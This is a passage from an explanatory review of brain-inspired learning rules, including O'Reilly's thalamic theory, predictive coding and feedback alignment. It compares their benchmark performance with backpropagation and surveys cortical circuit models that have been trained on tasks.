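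The thalamus supplies the outcome that two-phase learning needs. The pulvinar does this for the back of the cortex, and the mediodorsal nucleus does it for frontal areas. Each relay cell in these regions receives two kinds of input. Many synapses of ordinary strength from layer 6 of higher cortical areas together produce a pattern of activity that represents a prediction. A few very strong synapses come from layer 5 cells in a lower area. These cells burst every 100 to 200 milliseconds and, in his account, are otherwise silent. Each burst replaces the prediction with a copy of what the lower area is representing.

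The relay cells send both patterns back to the cortex, one after the other. The higher areas therefore go through a prediction and then an outcome about every 200 milliseconds, which would be nearly 290,000 cycles in a 16-hour day. In vision, for example, the primary visual area would train the secondary area to predict its activity. The error exists only as the change in firing between the two patterns, and no cell calculates it. The change spreads through the two-way connections, as it did in the looped chain, and each synapse responds to the change at its own location.

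This removes two of the older objections. The network needs no teacher, because it can compare each prediction with what happens next, and the regular bursts mark the phases. O'Reilly has built the theory into his Axon simulations.

The theory gives an unusually complete account, but much of it is still untested, and the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. Anatomists have established that the pulvinar receives a few strong inputs from layer 5 and many weaker ones from layer 6. The theory requires the layer 6 inputs to produce a detailed prediction on their own, but Murray Sherman and Ray Guillery, whose anatomical work O'Reilly draws on, classed them as modulators, which adjust a relay cell's response to its strong inputs. The evidence on synapses comes from a single experiment by Jang and colleagues in hippocampal slices.

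O'Reilly's main objection to theories with explicit errors is that they require separate populations of neurons for predictions, outcomes and errors, with pathways that keep the signals apart. He thinks this separation is unlikely because cells in every layer of the cortex are heavily interconnected. He also objects that standard predictive coding sends only errors forward, whereas higher areas clearly represent the stimulus itself.

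Experiments in mice provide evidence for error neurons. In 2012 Georg Keller and colleagues had mice run through a virtual corridor and briefly froze the scene as they ran. Some neurons in layer 2/3 of visual cortex responded strongly to the halt. In 2023 Sean O'Toole, Hassana Oyibo and Keller labelled cells that were active during different kinds of mismatch and examined which genes they expressed. One genetic type was more common among cells that responded when there was less visual motion than expected, and another among cells that responded when there was more. This suggests that the cortex could represent positive and negative errors with separate populations of neurons.

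Jang and colleagues argue that neurons respond less to expected events because they adapt to continued activity, so a stronger response to a surprise doesn't prove that a neuron computes errors. Adaptation may explain many of the older results. It less convincingly explains why a neuron becomes active when the scene stops, since the halt removes visual input. But Keller's experiments don't show that synapses learn from these responses, or that the responses carry errors through many layers as backpropagation would. The experiments do make separate error neurons plausible and weaken O'Reilly's claim that only one theory fits the circuit.

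His objection is also much weaker against the theory that dendrites carry the errors, because in that theory each pyramidal cell carries both signals. Francioni and colleagues' results don't easily distinguish the two theories. The dendritic signals followed changes in the error, which seems to fit O'Reilly's account, but the team averaged the error over two-second windows, each long enough for about ten of his cycles. A decisive experiment would record cortex and pulvinar together at millisecond resolution and then block the layer 5 bursts. If O'Reilly is right, the animal should stop learning new predictions but still be able to use old ones.

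### Learning without backpropagation's gradient

All these theories are less appealing if the cortex doesn't approximate backpropagation. Song, Millidge and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring neural activity before plasticity as a foundation for learning beyond backpropagation*, argue that the cortex follows a different principle, prospective configuration. Neurons first settle into the pattern of activity that would produce the right output, and the synapses then change to make that pattern permanent. In the predictive coding chain, h moved from 0.5 to 0.8 before either weight changed. Song and colleagues think this shift is an advantage, although earlier theorists had treated it as a flaw and tried to suppress it.

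In their example, a bear sees a river and expects to hear water and smell salmon. One day it smells the salmon but hears nothing, perhaps because its ear is injured. Suppose the sight activates one hidden neuron, which predicts both the sound and the smell, and all the weights are 1. Both predictions start at 1, but the correct values are 0 for the sound and 1 for the smell.

Backpropagation reduces the weights from sight to the hidden neuron and from the hidden neuron to sound. With a step size of 0.2, the sound prediction falls to 0.64. The smell prediction also falls, to 0.80, although it was correct. In a predictive coding network, the hidden neuron settles at 0.67 before the weights change. The smell prediction would be too low at that level, so the network increases the weight to smell while it reduces the other two. A step size of 0.5 reduces the sound prediction by about the same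 amount, to 0.65, but the smell prediction falls only to 0.93.

Less interference of this kind should help an animal that learns from one event at a time and needs to do so without damaging what it already knows. Song and colleagues report better learning than with backpropagation in several simulated tasks chosen to resemble these conditions.

They also reanalysed experiments on people. In one, volunteers moved a stick towards a target while a force pushed it off course, one way when the screen was blue and the other way when it was red. The experimenters later combined the red screen with the force that usually went with blue, and afterwards the volunteers' movements on blue trials had changed too. Backpropagation in a simple network can't explain this, because the blue input was inactive when the screen was red, so its weights wouldn't change. In a predictive coding network, the familiar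 force reactivates a hidden neuron that stands for the blue context, and that neuron's connections change.

The comparison is only with a feedforward network, in which the outcome can't affect the hidden neurons until the weights change. A network with loops could receive the force as an input, infer the context from it and still learn by backpropagation. The behaviour is good evidence that people infer the context before they learn, but weaker evidence about how their synapses change.

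As an account of the cortical circuit, prospective configuration has the same strengths and weaknesses as the networks that implement it. Recordings show that an unexpected reward quickly changes activity in several cortical areas, as the theory requires, but many other theories predict this too. Predictive coding networks also need time for their activity to settle before they learn. Song and colleagues respond that the weights can change while the activity is still settling. The early updates then resemble backpropagation, and the later ones resemble prospective configuration.

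The dispute with O'Reilly is narrower than it seems. His outcome phase imposes the full outcome on the network, so hidden activity moves a long way before the weights change. In the looped chain, it moves from 0.67 to 1. Equilibrium propagation matches the gradient because it uses a tiny nudge, whereas his theory uses a large one. The cortex he describes might therefore follow something close to prospective configuration, even though he presents it as approximating backpropagation. If so, requiring a theory to approximate backpropagation would be too strict, because networks can improve their predictions in other ways.

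The components a generic cortex needs depend on which theory of learning it follows. Predictive coding needs error neurons, which the Potjans–Diesmann wiring table doesn't specify. Computing errors in dendrites requires neurons with at least two compartments. O'Reilly's theory could use simpler neurons but needs a working pulvinar and careful timing. A builder could use whichever method trains the circuit best, without waiting for neuroscientists to agree on which one the brain uses, but success would then be weaker evidence that the cortex's own learning rules are enough.

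## How well brain-inspired learning rules perform

A learning rule can fit the cortex's anatomy and still learn badly, so researchers usually test one by training an ordinary artificial network with it and comparing the result with the same network trained by backpropagation. Most comparisons use standard sets of labelled images. MNIST contains 70,000 small grey images of handwritten digits. CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, and CIFAR-100 has the same number in a hundred classes. ImageNet is much harder, with about 1.28 million larger photographs in 1,000 classes, so random guessing would be right 0.1 per cent of the time.

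These tests are easier than the task a simulated cortex would face. Nearly all the networks use non-spiking units, and people have labelled every training image. A rule that passes may still fail in a spiking circuit that has to learn without labels.

### The 2018 results

Brain-inspired rules performed poorly in the first large comparison. Bartunov, Santoro and colleagues (2018) tested feedback alignment and several forms of target propagation, in which each layer receives a target for its activity instead of an error, in *Assessing the Scalability of Biologically-Motivated Deep Learning Algorithms and Architectures*. Many of them did well on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, one form of target propagation roughly matched backpropagation in a fully connected network, although it still used a backpropagated gradient near the output. On ImageNet, backpropagation reached 28.6 per cent accuracy, feedback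 alignment 6.9 per cent and the best form of target propagation 1.7 per cent.

Backpropagation itself scored low because Bartunov and colleagues adopted a restriction from biology. Most image networks at the time were convolutional, meaning they applied the same weights at every position in the picture. Neurons in different parts of the visual cortex have no known way to keep their weights identical, so the team gave each position its own weights. With shared weights, backpropagation reached 36.1 per cent.

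The comparison did not favour backpropagation, because Bartunov and colleagues looked for network designs that suited target propagation, then searched for good settings separately for each method. Even so, they thought it was too early to dismiss the rules, because deeper networks might need more careful tuning and engineers had spent years adapting convolutional networks to backpropagation.

Within months, *Biologically-plausible learning algorithms can scale to large datasets* (2018) tested feedback weights that share only their signs with the forward weights, and came much closer to backpropagation's performance on ImageNet. This makes the weight transport problem easier but doesn't remove it, since something still has to keep the signs matched.

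### Predictive coding on deeper networks

Predictive coding has since made the most progress. Its main obstacle was depth. In networks of more than about seven layers, the error stayed near the output and the early layers received almost no signal. *Towards the Training of Deeper Predictive Coding Neural Networks* (2025) found that accuracy dropped significantly as layers were added, and that rebalancing the errors and changing the weight updates largely prevented the drop.

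Innocenti, Achour and Buckley (2025) trained much deeper networks in *μPC*, with up to 128 layers and shortcuts that carry each layer's input past it. They did this by rescaling the connections according to the network's width and depth, which kept activity from dying out or exploding as it passed through the layers. The networks reached about 98 per cent accuracy on MNIST after five passes through the data, and about 89 per cent on Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing pictures, after fewer than fifteen. A network with two or three layers can do as well on MNIST, so the result shows that the method can train 128 layers, but not that the extra layers improve performance.

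The method also takes a lot of computation on an ordinary computer. Before each weight update, Innocenti and colleagues let the activity settle for as many steps as the network had hidden layers, and accuracy fell when they allowed only one step. Each step requires calculating forwards and backwards through every layer. By a rough count, an update in the 128-layer network takes more than 80 times as much arithmetic as one with backpropagation.

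*Training a Predictive Coding Network on ImageNet using Equilibrium Propagation* (Kerjan, Høier and Scellier, June 2026) reports the most convincing result on a hard task. For each batch of pictures, a ten-layer predictive coding network settled twice, once with its output nudged towards the right answers and once with it nudged away. The difference between the two settled states determined how the weights changed. The network reached 66.2 per cent accuracy on full-size ImageNet, against 67.7 per cent for backpropagation, but training took 18 days on one graphics processor, compared with 36 hours for backpropagation. A version with a single nudge reached 65.3 per cent in 10 days.

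This doesn't directly reverse the 2018 result. The network is convolutional, so it shares weights across positions, which Bartunov and colleagues had excluded. Its feedback also uses the forward weights in reverse, which the methods they were testing were meant to avoid. A rule restricted to what a real synapse can detect might still do poorly on their version of the test.

In *Circular Predictive Coding Unlocks Effective Depth*, Salvatori and Forasassi (2026) avoided the need for a deep stack of layers in a way that looks more like cortex. They joined the ends of a network with two to four layers to make a loop, and let activity circulate until it settled. Each trip around the loop has the effect of adding several layers, but the error only ever travels a short distance. On ImageNet shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, a loop with 7.2 million parameters (adjustable numbers, mostly weights) reached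 39.3 per cent accuracy. The same kind of network reached 39.2 per cent when trained with the exact gradient at its settled state, which is the equivalent of backpropagation for such a loop.

The loop could also solve hard Sudoku puzzles, which require many deductions that depend on earlier ones. Puzzles with longer chains of deductions needed more passes around the loop, as if the network were working through them in order. A version that settled repeatedly, starting each time from its previous answer, solved 85.7 per cent of the test puzzles with only 105,000 parameters. It solved 99.3 per cent when it attempted 1,024 relabelled copies of each puzzle and kept its most confident answer. Salvatori and Forasassi give no backpropagation result for this task, so these scores don't show how the rule compares with backpropagation.

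### Feedback alignment and other cheap rules

Methods that need no settling are faster but less accurate. Direct feedback alignment sends the output error straight to every layer through fixed random weights. In *Nonlinear Direct Feedback Alignment for Scalable Backpropagation-Free Training*, Lin, Fan and colleagues (2026) tested it on ImageNet with a 32-layer network divided into three blocks. It reached 44.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 69.2 per cent for backpropagation. In a small transformer, the type of network behind large language models, it reached 0.7 per cent, compared with 73.6 per cent with backpropagation.

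Lin and colleagues then replaced the fixed feedback weights with small helper networks. Each helper learns to predict the label from one block's activity, and the block learns from the helper's estimate of how that activity affects the answer. This raised accuracy to 61.3 per cent in the 32-layer network and 66.3 per cent in the transformer. Both figures overstate how well the method works as a model of the brain, because backpropagation still trained the layers inside each block.

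The advantage is speed. In the 32-layer network, the backward calculation took 3.45 milliseconds with backpropagation, 0.24 with fixed random feedback and 0.78 with the helpers. These times assume that all blocks compute at the same time and exclude the forward pass, which all three methods need.

Forward-only methods have no backward pass. PEPITA, for example, runs each image through the network twice, altering the image the second time according to the error from the first. In Lin and colleagues' tests, it reached 56.8 per cent accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a four-layer network, where backpropagation reached 81.4 per cent. With a larger network, backpropagation's accuracy rose to 91.0 per cent but PEPITA's fell to 53.0 per cent, which is a bad sign for using it to train a whole cortex.

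Hebbian learning can train part of a network without an error signal. *Guiding Sparse Neural Networks with Neurobiological Principles to Elicit Biologically Plausible Representations* (Inoue, Röhrbein and Knoblauch, 2026) describes a network whose hidden neurons compete to represent the input and learn without using the labels. Only the output layer learns from mistakes, partly by trying small random changes to its weights and favouring those that reduce the error. The team limited this trial and error to the output layer because it scales poorly. With one hidden layer, the method scored slightly below backpropagation on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

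The evidence is thinner for spiking networks. Korcsak-Gorzo and colleagues trained one with e-prop to recognise MNIST digits recorded as streams of spikes. Adding biological features, such as continuous weight updates, didn't harm its accuracy, but they compared versions of e-prop with one another, not with backpropagation. They also ran e-prop in networks of up to 2 million neurons, where they measured computing time rather than how well the networks learned.

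### Language models

Language is a harder test than pictures, and researchers have only begun to try local rules on it. Salvatori and Forasassi used a local rule to train a looped transformer with 8.7 million parameters to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word. They measured perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens that would give the same uncertainty, so lower is better. On simple children's stories, the model scored 13.0 with the local rule and 13.3 with the exact gradient, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On Wikipedia articles, the scores were 110.8 and 112.6, respectively.

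The rule therefore did not reduce accuracy at this size. But the comparison was with another looped model, so it doesn't show how far either is behind an ordinary transformer. A perplexity of 111 is poor, even for a small model. Letting the activity settle naturally was too slow, so Salvatori and Forasassi used a numerical solver, with 150 steps per update on the stories and 400 on Wikipedia.

Wang, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Streamlined optical training of large-scale modern deep learning architectures*, used direct feedback alignment on a far larger transformer, with 1.07 billion parameters. The random feedback directly trained about 330 million of them, and backpropagation trained the rest. The final loss was about the same as with backpropagation alone under the same settings, but those settings suited feedback alignment, and backpropagation did best with different ones. The training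 text was film dialogue of only 1.2 million tokens, about one for every 900 parameters, and the model could process just 24 tokens at a time. The experiment shows that the method can run at this size, but gives little evidence of how well it would learn from a large body of text.

### Spiking language models

Some language models use spikes, which can make them sound closer to the cortex than they are. Whether such a model is evidence about the cortex's learning rules depends on how it got its weights. Its builders could have trained it with a local rule or with backpropagation, or converted it from an ordinary model already trained with backpropagation.

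In 2025, a group led by the Chinese Academy of Sciences released SpikingBrain in versions with 7 billion and 76 billion parameters. The group built it from Qwen2.5, an ordinary language model, by changing the attention mechanism and continuing training with backpropagation on about 150 billion tokens. SpikingBrain's spikes come from how it encodes the activity of its units. SpikeGPT, a 2023 model with up to 216 million parameters, was trained from scratch, though also with backpropagation.

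Both models are evidence that spiking units can process language, perhaps with less energy, but not that a cortical learning rule could have produced their weights.

### Weaker rules or less tuning

The table lists the best results above that include a numerical comparison. The gap is in percentage points of accuracy, except in the last row.

| Rule | Tested by | Dataset | Network | Result | Gap to backpropagation |
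|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive coding with equilibrium propagation | Kerjan and colleagues | ImageNet | 10 layers, convolutional | 66.2% | 1.5 behind |
| Direct feedback alignment with helper networks | Lin and colleagues | ImageNet | Small transformer in blocks | 66.3% | 7.3 behind |
| Direct feedback alignment with fixed weights | Lin and colleagues | ImageNet | 32 layers in 3 blocks | 44.2% | 25.0 behind |
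| Feedback alignment, layer by layer | Bartunov and colleagues | ImageNet | 8 layers, no shared weights | 6.9% | 21.7 behind |
| Target propagation | Bartunov and colleagues | ImageNet | 8 layers, no shared weights | 1.7% | 26.9 behind |
| Forward-only (PEPITA) | Lin and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4 layers | 56.8% | 24.6 behind |
| Predictive coding in a loop | Salvatori and Forasassi | Wikipedia text | 8.7 million parameters | Perplexity 110.8 | 1.8 better than the exact gradient |

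The gaps could mean that the rules are weaker, or that researchers have spent far less effort on them. For predictive coding, lack of tuning explains a good deal of the gap. Kerjan and colleagues changed the settling formula slightly so that a unit silenced by its input would stay silent unless the feedback was strong. With the same number of settling steps, the error on CIFAR-10 fell from 23.0 to 7.8 per cent. Choices unrelated to the learning rule can matter as much. Changing the loss function on the shrunken ImageNet raised accuracy by about 11 points for both equilibrium propagation and backpropagation.

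Poor tuning can also hurt backpropagation, so a local rule's wins deserve as much suspicion as its losses. When Wang and colleagues trained a network of 1.3 billion parameters to predict the climate, backpropagation did much worse than feedback alignment, which they partly attributed to settings that suited their own method.

Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation for feedback alignment's weak results. Lin and colleagues argue that fixed feedback weights can't carry the right information, because a hidden unit's effect on the output depends on the current activity of later layers. Their experiments support this, since accuracy rose as the feedback came closer to what backpropagation computes. A 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 reached 72.7 per cent with fixed feedback. Letting the feedback weights learn added only one point, but helper networks that could also respond to the current activity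 reached 85.4 per cent, compared with 92.2 per cent for backpropagation.

Most of the difference in speed comes from the hardware. Kerjan and colleagues found that the best number of settling steps was about equal to the number of layers. Since each step updates every layer, the arithmetic on an ordinary chip grows with the square of the depth, whereas for backpropagation it grows in proportion to depth. In a brain, or in a physical device built to settle by itself, all the layers would change at once and much of this slowdown would disappear. Kerjan and colleagues say it is unclear whether anyone could build such a device efficiently for predictive coding. A cortex simulated on ordinary chips would still have to compute every step.

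Special hardware has helped only slightly so far. Wang and colleagues built a device that scatters laser light to multiply the error by random weights, using less than 30 watts. It could send each part of the error as just −1, 0 or 1 with no noticeable loss in performance, which is encouraging for the idea that the brain could learn from noisy feedback. But training the language model took about 20 hours with the device and 2 hours with ordinary backpropagation. The device was faster only in their largest speed test, on a network of 96 wide layers, where it took 13.09 milliseconds per example compared with 13.39 for backpropagation.

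### How the gap changes with scale

Feedback alignment falls further behind backpropagation as networks get deeper. On CIFAR-10, Lin and colleagues found that fixed random feedback was 10 points behind in a four-layer network and 20 points behind in a 32-layer network cut into four blocks. The gap grew to 32 points when they cut the same network into sixteen blocks, which left less of the training to backpropagation. In 2022 Matthew Filipovich and colleagues trained transformer language models of several sizes with direct feedback alignment and found no size at which the computation saved would make up for the worse predictions.

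Predictive coding does better, but there are fewer measurements of it. Kerjan and colleagues' five-layer networks came within about half a point of backpropagation on every dataset, and the gap grew to 1.5 points with ten layers and full-size pictures. Two sizes aren't enough to establish a trend, and the larger network also had a harder task.

The tests are still tiny by the standards of current AI. In October 2025, *Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* identified training networks of more than ten layers on ImageNet as the main challenge for local rules. Kerjan and colleagues had reached ten layers by June 2026. Salvatori and Forasassi's language model learned from 48 million tokens, at least 20,000 times fewer than the trillions used to train a large language model. If predictive coding kept its twelvefold slowdown on ImageNet, a three-month training run would take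 three years.

### Tasks where local rules may do better

Standard tests suit backpropagation partly because they let the network average over a batch of examples before each update and return to every example many times, while an animal usually can't do either.

Local rules have sometimes outperformed backpropagation under conditions closer to those in which animals learn. Song and colleagues' networks did so when learning from single examples, little data or alternating tasks. Inoue and colleagues report that their Hebbian method learned better from a few examples and was harder to fool with deliberately altered pictures. But both teams used small networks on simple pictures, and many methods that work on MNIST have failed on harder data.

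The advantage may also disappear in the versions that perform best on standard tests. Song and colleagues attribute their improvement to large shifts in activity before the weights change. Kerjan and colleagues use a small nudge that nearly eliminates those shifts. Their training curves changed with the batch size but hardly differed from backpropagation's. A network trained this way should therefore forget old tasks about as readily as one trained with backpropagation. It would be useful to know whether the large shifts that help with single examples also work on ImageNet.

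A fair test would need tight controls like those in *Understanding Sample Efficiency in Predictive Coding* (2026), which gives both methods the same starting weights and examples and lets each use its best learning rate, with updates after either one example or 64. Its main networks have only 20 inputs and 20 outputs, so the same design would have to be repeated at a much larger scale.

In the meantime, engineers can train a network with backpropagation and then use predictive coding to adapt it to new conditions. They can switch methods because, as *Predictive Coding-based Deep Neural Network Fine-tuning for Computationally Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2025) points out, a standard predictive coding network gives the same answers after training as an ordinary network with the same weights. The result might be a useful product, but most of its knowledge would come from backpropagation, so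 its success would not show that a cortical rule can learn from scratch.

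## What cortical circuit models have learned to do

Most networks trained with local learning rules have little of the brain's anatomy. Other models copy the cortex's layers, cell types and connection probabilities, and several of them can now perform tasks.

How a model's weights changed matters as much as how well the model scores. In outside training, a program that can inspect the whole network sets the weights, usually by backpropagation. In a self-taught model, each synapse changes by a local rule while the circuit runs. Outside training can show that a cortical circuit can hold the solution to a task, but not that the circuit would find that solution with rules like the brain's, as a generic cortex would have to.

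### A visual cortex trained by backpropagation

In *A data-based large-scale model for primary visual cortex* (2022), Chen, Scherr and Maass trained a model of the mouse's primary visual cortex, the first cortical area to process signals from the eyes. Yazan Billeh and colleagues at the Allen Institute had built the model from anatomical and electrical measurements. It has 51,978 point neurons, including three kinds of inhibitory cell, and neurons that are further apart are less likely to connect. The neurons come in 111 versions, each fitted to recordings from a real cell. A separate set of 17,400 filters turns pictures into the signals that the thalamus would send.

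The model had to perform five tasks with a single set of weights. It judged whether a striped pattern was tilted by more or less than 45 degrees, with the tilt always within two degrees of 45. It named handwritten digits from MNIST. It reported whether a photograph differed from the one before, and did the same for still stripes. It also received seven cues on the left and right and, after a delay, chose the side that had more. Chen and colleagues read out the answers by counting spikes from assigned groups of 30 excitatory cells in layer 5, which sends signals out of the cortex.

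With its original weights, the model averaged close to 42 per cent, which is what guessing would give. Chen and colleagues then trained it with backpropagation through time, without adding or removing any connections. They kept excitatory synapses excitatory and inhibitory ones inhibitory, and penalised unrealistic firing rates. The average rose to 94.3 per cent.

| Task | Trained model | Mice in similar experiments |
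|---|---|---|
| Fine differences in angle | 93.2% | about 83% |
| Handwritten digits | 92.1% | not tested |
| Change of photograph | 92.1% | about 73–77% |
| Change of stripes | 94.6% | about 60% |
| Counting cues on each side | 99.3% | about 85% |

The comparison with mice favors the model, because the animals had to remember things for longer and may also have been distracted or lost interest. The model's digit score is no better than a simple linear classifier's on the raw pixels, although the model's neurons were noisy and it also had to perform four other tasks.

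The model's anatomy helped it learn. When Chen and colleagues kept the number of connections but placed them at random, ignoring layers and distance, the network learned much more slowly and never became as accurate. Replacing the 111 kinds of neuron with two did less harm. The full model was close to its best after four passes through the training data. This seems to be partly because its connections are mostly short, so an error at one output neuron first changes that neuron's neighbours and spreads to the rest of the network only gradually.

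The measured starting weights mattered much less. With random weights, the model learned more slowly in the first few passes but ended up equally accurate. This is encouraging for a generic cortex, which would have to start from random weights. Convolutional networks did better than the cortical model on clean digits, but their accuracy collapsed when the pictures were noisy, while the cortical model's held up.

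None of this is evidence about the cortex's own learning rules. Chen and colleagues used backpropagation because, they explain, there is too little data on plasticity to reproduce the real process. Two of them, Scherr and Maass, had helped develop a more brain-like rule, e-prop, two years earlier, but the team considered backpropagation through time the most powerful method available for spiking networks.

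E-prop might well work poorly in this model. Most neurons affect the answer only through other neurons that influence the layer 5 groups, and e-prop leaves out such indirect effects. Random feedback weights could still send every neuron some learning signal, but whether that would be enough is an open question.

Training also changed the circuit's connection strengths a good deal, though it kept the measured wiring. The median inhibitory weight rose 160-fold, from 0.03 to 4.80 picoamperes, while the median excitatory weight fell by about 30 per cent.

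### How a readout can do the learning

Chen and colleagues also found that a trained output stage can make an untrained cortical model appear capable. They kept the model's original weights fixed and trained only a set of simple output units, added to receive signals from every neuron. Average accuracy was 87.0 per cent. It fell to 53.7 per cent when the output units received signals only from the small groups of neurons in layer 5.

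A large, varied network can produce this effect without learning anything. It turns each input into a pattern of activity rich enough that a simple unit receiving all of it can usually produce the answer. Engineers use this property in reservoir computing, where the network stays fixed and only the output weights change. O'Reilly compares the fast plasticity in the cortex's output neurons to this method.

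Anyone who claims that a simulated cortex has learned a task should therefore report what the same readout achieves when the cortex is frozen. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, a score of 85 per cent with a readout from every neuron would have been no evidence that the cortex had learned.

### Training a circuit to imitate recordings

Ito, Haufler and colleagues (2026), in *Deep-learning-assisted simulation of a cortical circuit*, built a newer model of the same area, with about 67,000 neurons of 19 types and 24.3 million connections. Its connection probabilities come mainly from electron microscopy, including the MICrONS data, and its synaptic strengths from recordings of connected pairs of cells.

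The researchers trained the model to behave like neurons recorded in mice that were looking at moving stripes or a grey screen. They didn't train it to do a task, because they doubted that any one task could capture what the primary visual cortex is for. Backpropagation adjusted the weights until each cell type had roughly the right range of firing rates and the right preferences for angle and direction. Training took about six and a half hours on one graphics processor, so it is practical for an ordinary laboratory to repeat it with different assumptions.

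The median score for firing during moving stripes rose from 0.21 to 0.70 on Ito and colleagues' measure of similarity to the recordings. The model's score for responses to natural scenes also rose, from 0.24 to 0.65, although its training included no photographs. In the model, one type of layer 5 cell responded less reliably to images than the other two, although all three had the same training targets. Ito and colleagues then checked this prediction against the MICrONS recordings and found the same difference.

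The model has learned to respond like visual cortex, but it hasn't learned to use its responses for anything. The recordings also leave the weights largely undetermined. Ito and colleagues trained ten more models without the penalty that kept synaptic strengths close to the measured distributions. These models matched the recordings about as well, but their connections followed different patterns. In the original models, for example, excitatory cells in layer 2/3 tended to have stronger connections if they preferred the same direction of movement. Without the penalty, that tendency disappeared, and cells that preferred similar angles had weaker connections.

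This means neuroscientists can't infer the real weights just by matching activity. It is mildly encouraging for engineers, though, because it suggests that many different sets of weights would work. But not every part of the circuit tolerates error. When Ito and colleagues silenced the inhibitory cells with the strongest outputs, which made up only about 1 per cent of all the neurons, firing rates rose across the network and cells became less selective.

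Training a circuit model with an outside algorithm no longer requires point neurons either. Machine Learning for Science (2025) describes Jaxley, a simulator that uses backpropagation to adjust properties of detailed neuron models, including cell size and the number of ion channels. Like the visual cortex models, these can learn either to match recordings or to solve a task.

### Cortical data as a head start

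Another approach uses an ordinary artificial network and takes only some measurements from the cortex. In *Harnessing cortical geometry, wiring, and function as inductive biases*, Shakiba, Rokni and colleagues (2026) used MICrONS data on excitatory neurons to build recurrent networks, each with 312 units that feed back to one another. They set the starting weight between two units according to how closely the activity of the two corresponding neurons had matched while the mouse watched films. They also gave each unit its neuron's position and penalised long connections during training.

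An outside program then trained the networks on three simple tasks: combining two cues to choose a direction, judging the main direction in a noisy picture, and either responding to a signal or holding back. The best version's average accuracy on these tasks was 98.5, 88.0 and 95.1 per cent, respectively. A plain network with random starting weights reached 62.5 per cent on the first task and stayed near chance, about 50 per cent, on the other two.

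Those large gains probably come more from good starting weights than from cortical wiring. When Shakiba and colleagues shuffled the starting weights among the pairs of units, the results hardly changed (96.3, 84.7 and 95.1 per cent), so it didn't matter which real neurons a weight had come from. Drawing new weights from the same distribution worsened performance, which is hard to reconcile with the shuffling result, so it is unclear what produced the gains.

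The plain network was also a weak baseline. In 2019 Guangyu Robert Yang and colleagues trained a single ordinary recurrent network, of about the same size, on 20 tasks of this general kind. A network that still performs at chance on a respond-or-hold-back task most likely had poor starting weights or too little training. A more persuasive test would compare the cortical starting weights with the best hand-designed ones, on a task that is hard for both.

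### A cortex and striatum that learn by themselves

The clearest example of a self-taught circuit is a model by Anand Pathak and Richard Granger at Dartmouth College, Earl Miller at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and their colleagues. The model learned a task that Miller's laboratory had earlier given to animals, according to MIT News' *Biology-based brain model matches animals in learning, enables new discovery*. On each trial, the animal had to assign a pattern of dots to one of two categories. It could learn the categories only from its successes and failures.

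The model combines four parts. In the cortex, excitatory neurons form small groups and compete through inhibitory neurons, and the most active ones silence the rest. A brainstem part supplies a rhythm. The striatum receives the cortex's output and helps choose the answer. Cells that release the chemical acetylcholine add some randomness, which makes the model try different answers at first. As the model learns, the cortex and striatum strengthen connections that suppress these cells, and its choices become more consistent.

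The team's software project, Neuroblox, has published a simplified version, *Synaptic Plasticity and Reinforcement Learning*, in which connections between two cortical areas change by a Hebbian rule. Connections from the cortex to the striatum change by a three-factor rule, which is a Hebbian rule that also depends on dopamine. The program doesn't calculate a derivative for any weight.

According to MIT News, the full model learned the task at about the same pace as the animals, with similarly erratic progress. The team had not fitted it to their recordings. As the model improved, its cortex and striatum became more synchronised in the beta band, a range of brain rhythms, as they had in the animals. The designers had built in some of this synchrony, because they revised the model until it met known constraints on how rhythms synchronise neurons, and the simplified version has a 16-hertz rhythm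 from the start. The informative result is therefore that synchrony increased with learning.

The most striking result was that about 20 per cent of the model's neurons were "incongruent", meaning that the model tended to give the wrong answer when they were active. Granger's team hadn't expected this and first took it for a quirk of the simulation. They then found neurons of the same kind in Miller's earlier recordings, where nobody had noticed them. Miller suggests that such cells might help an animal to try alternatives in case the rules change. Finding them in old data is good evidence that the model captures something real about this circuit.

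It is much weaker evidence that the circuit could become a general learner, because the task has only two answers. Also, in the simplified version, reward acts only on the synapses between cortex and striatum, which largely avoids the credit assignment problem.

The learning may also depend on careful tuning. The Neuroblox tutorial warns that its version of the model is "highly sensitive to the parameters" and stops learning if a user changes the learning rate or the amount of randomness too much. In the tutorial's printed 100-trial run, the model got three of the first ten trials right and two of the last ten. That version has fewer than 40 cortical neurons and exists to teach the software, so its failures don't carry over to the full model. But a model that needs careful tuning for one small task would be hard to scale up. A companion tutorial, Neuroblox's *Biomimetic Model of Corticostriatal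 Micro-assemblies*, uses pictures of only 15 by 15 pixels.

Granger says the team has since added more brain regions and chemicals to the model so that it can handle more varied tasks. He, Miller and other members have founded a company, Neuroblox.ai, to test treatments for brain disorders rather than to build AI.

### Other self-taught models

A few models learn by their own rules across more of the cortex. *A brain-constrained neural model of cognition and language with NEST* describes a network of spiking neurons, divided into 12 connected areas, that learns words for actions and objects by Hebbian plasticity. Neurons that are repeatedly active together during learning form a cell assembly, a strongly connected group that can extend across several areas and link a word to what it refers to. Learning these associations is much simpler than understanding a sentence. The main purpose of the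 work was to show that a standard simulation program could reproduce the results of an older one, and the measure of success was where the assemblies formed.

O'Reilly's spiking Axon models may be more versatile. He reports that they learn "a wide range of challenging cognitively motivated tasks", but his 2026 paper gives no network sizes or scores, so we can't use it to rank Axon against the other models. Earlier work does support his theory. In 2021, he and three colleagues described a non-spiking predecessor that learned to predict what would come next in films of moving objects. Without any labels, which a generic cortex wouldn't have either, it learned to group the objects by shape, much as people do.

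Less realistic circuits have done better on standard tests. In 2015 Peter Diehl and Matthew Cook used a form of spike-timing-dependent plasticity to train a network of spiking neurons to 95 per cent accuracy on MNIST. They used the labels only afterwards, to assign a digit to each neuron. The result is slightly better than the visual cortex model's with backpropagation, but Diehl and Cook's network had only one task. It also had a single layer of learning synapses and none of the cortex's layered wiring, so its success doesn't show that the same rule would work in a realistic circuit.

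### Fly brains with frozen weights

Philip Shiu and colleagues' 2024 model of the fruit fly's brain produces feeding and grooming without any learning. The strength of each measured connection is proportional to its number of synapses, and each neuron excites or inhibits its targets depending on the chemical it probably releases. Zanichelli and colleagues, who include Shiu, note that most brain models still leave out neuromodulators and that connecting such models to a simulated body is not yet standard.

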